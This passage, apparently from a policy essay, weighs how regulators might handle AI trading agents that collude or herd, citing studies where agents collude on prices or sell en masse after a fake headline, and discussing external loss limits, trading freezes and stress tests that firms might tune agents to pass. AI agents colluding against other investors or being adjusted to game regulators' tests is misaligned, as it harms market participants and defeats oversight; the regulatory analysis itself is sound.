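Whether the two funds were careless depends partly on what they could have foreseen. Funds now have a weaker excuse for not expecting independent programs to collude, because researchers have shown how it happens. But a regulator would still have to prove what a careful fund would have done differently, and there is no standard test for collusion that the funds can be blamed for skipping. If both funds ran sensible checks and found nothing, nobody is held liable.

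#### Liability without fault

Strict liability would make the funds pay for the harm however careful they had been, without anyone having to prove intent. It would also give firms a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of, since firms would have to pay for harm from those too.

The harm is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the funds would have earned under competition. An expert has to estimate it. If the estimate of $16 could be wrong by 10% in either direction, the competitive profit might be anywhere from $14.40 to $17.60. The funds' $17.50 is within that range, so a court could not tell whether they had colluded.

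A court would also have to decide how much each fund owes. One fund might have used its program for years without changing it or doing harm, until the other fund changed its own. A fund that fears having to pay for profits it earned honestly may also trade less on what it knows. That would make prices less accurate, which is the same harm that collusion does.

#### Duties on the design of the system

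A third approach is to require firms to take certain precautions before they start trading. A regulator can then penalise a firm that skips them, without having to prove intent or measure the loss.

The collusion study suggests that a firm could test its program for collusion by letting several copies trade with each other, pushing the price with an outside order, and checking whether the copies respond with a burst of heavy trading. The firm could also hide past prices from the program and check whether profits fall to the competitive level. Banning the use of past prices would go too far, because traders have many legitimate uses for them. A ban also would not correct the learning error that produces collusion in noisy markets. More experimentation by the program might correct that error, but experiments with real money are expensive.

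Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven came with public code, and none of those enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. A broker or trading firm that used such a design would need to add controls that US and EU rules already require for other algorithms.

Design duties seem the most workable of the three approaches, because a named manager can answer for whether the firm ran a test. But if both funds pass every test and their programs collude anyway, no one is penalised and the other investors get nothing back. A regulator that noticed the pattern could at least order the funds to change their programs, and treat a refusal as a breach.

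Herding is even harder to fit into any of these schemes. If 400 investors' agents sell because of a fake headline, the authorities can prosecute whoever invented it, if they can find them, but each sale may have been a reasonable response to the news. Making every seller pay a share of the damage would penalise people for selling in a falling market, and investors might then sell even earlier to avoid the penalty.

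### Remedies for the whole market

Liability works poorly for herding, so regulators may have to look for herding in advance. They could run a stress test that gives many firms the same scenario and adds up what they would do. The Bank of England has already run such an exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario, to see how firms might all sell at once. With AI agents, the regulator could test the actual systems. Suppose 30 agents receive the same false report about a company and each sells 2% of the usual daily volume of its shares. No firm would notice a problem in its own test, but together the agents would sell 60% of a day's volume within minutes.

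Ross and colleagues want something similar, with regular checks on both the quality of each model in use and how alike the models are. This has considerable drawbacks. Firms would have to let an outsider test valuable strategies, and a result could be out of date as soon as a supplier updated its model. Firms might also adjust their agents to pass the test. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Their point about unforeseen crises also applies, because a regulator can only test the scenarios it thinks of. Using many varied scenarios and keeping them secret would help with both problems.

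Regulators could also require a variety of models, for example by limiting how much of a market may depend on any one. Ross and colleagues' figures suggest that going from one model to eight cuts the variance of their average behaviour by nearly half, and that adding hundreds more barely reduces it further. But regulators would need to measure how models behave, because models from different companies can be as alike as models from the same company.

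Some firms would then have to use a model they consider worse. Their clients would bear the cost, though the whole market would benefit. This would also weaken accountability, because a manager whose second-choice model lost money could fairly say that the regulator had ruled out the first choice.

Varying when agents trade may be cheaper than varying their models. In Wang and Saxena's market, agents that acted at different moments caused far fewer crashes, even though they all used the same model. A rule could require agents to wait a random period before acting on news. But every firm would want to sell first when the market falls, so none has much reason to adopt a delay unless the others must too. A delay would also slow agents that want to buy.

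Simple controls outside the language model produced the strongest results in that study. One froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall. Another stopped an agent from trading once it had lost more than 3% of a full position. Together they removed almost all of the agents' effect on the simulated crashes. Unlike a rule about which model to use, they let each firm keep the model it prefers.

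When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with one that sold the holding at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each sale lowered the price and pushed more agents to their own 3% limit. A fund manager could easily defend either rule to a client, and the selling rule might sound more prudent.

The controls disrupt trading even when the market is calm. In an average calm hour, the freeze halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. The Gemini agents tended to buy when the price dipped, so halting them removed buyers. Both controls together cut their trading by more than half. A looser threshold reduces false halts but lets the price fall further before the freeze begins.

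An investor whose agent stops also faces a risk. In the simulation, other investors knew what the share was worth and soon bought it back up to that price, so holding on was safe. In a real crisis, buyers may not know what the share is worth or may have no money to buy it. An investor who cannot sell at a 3% loss may then face a much larger one, and will want to know who set the limit.
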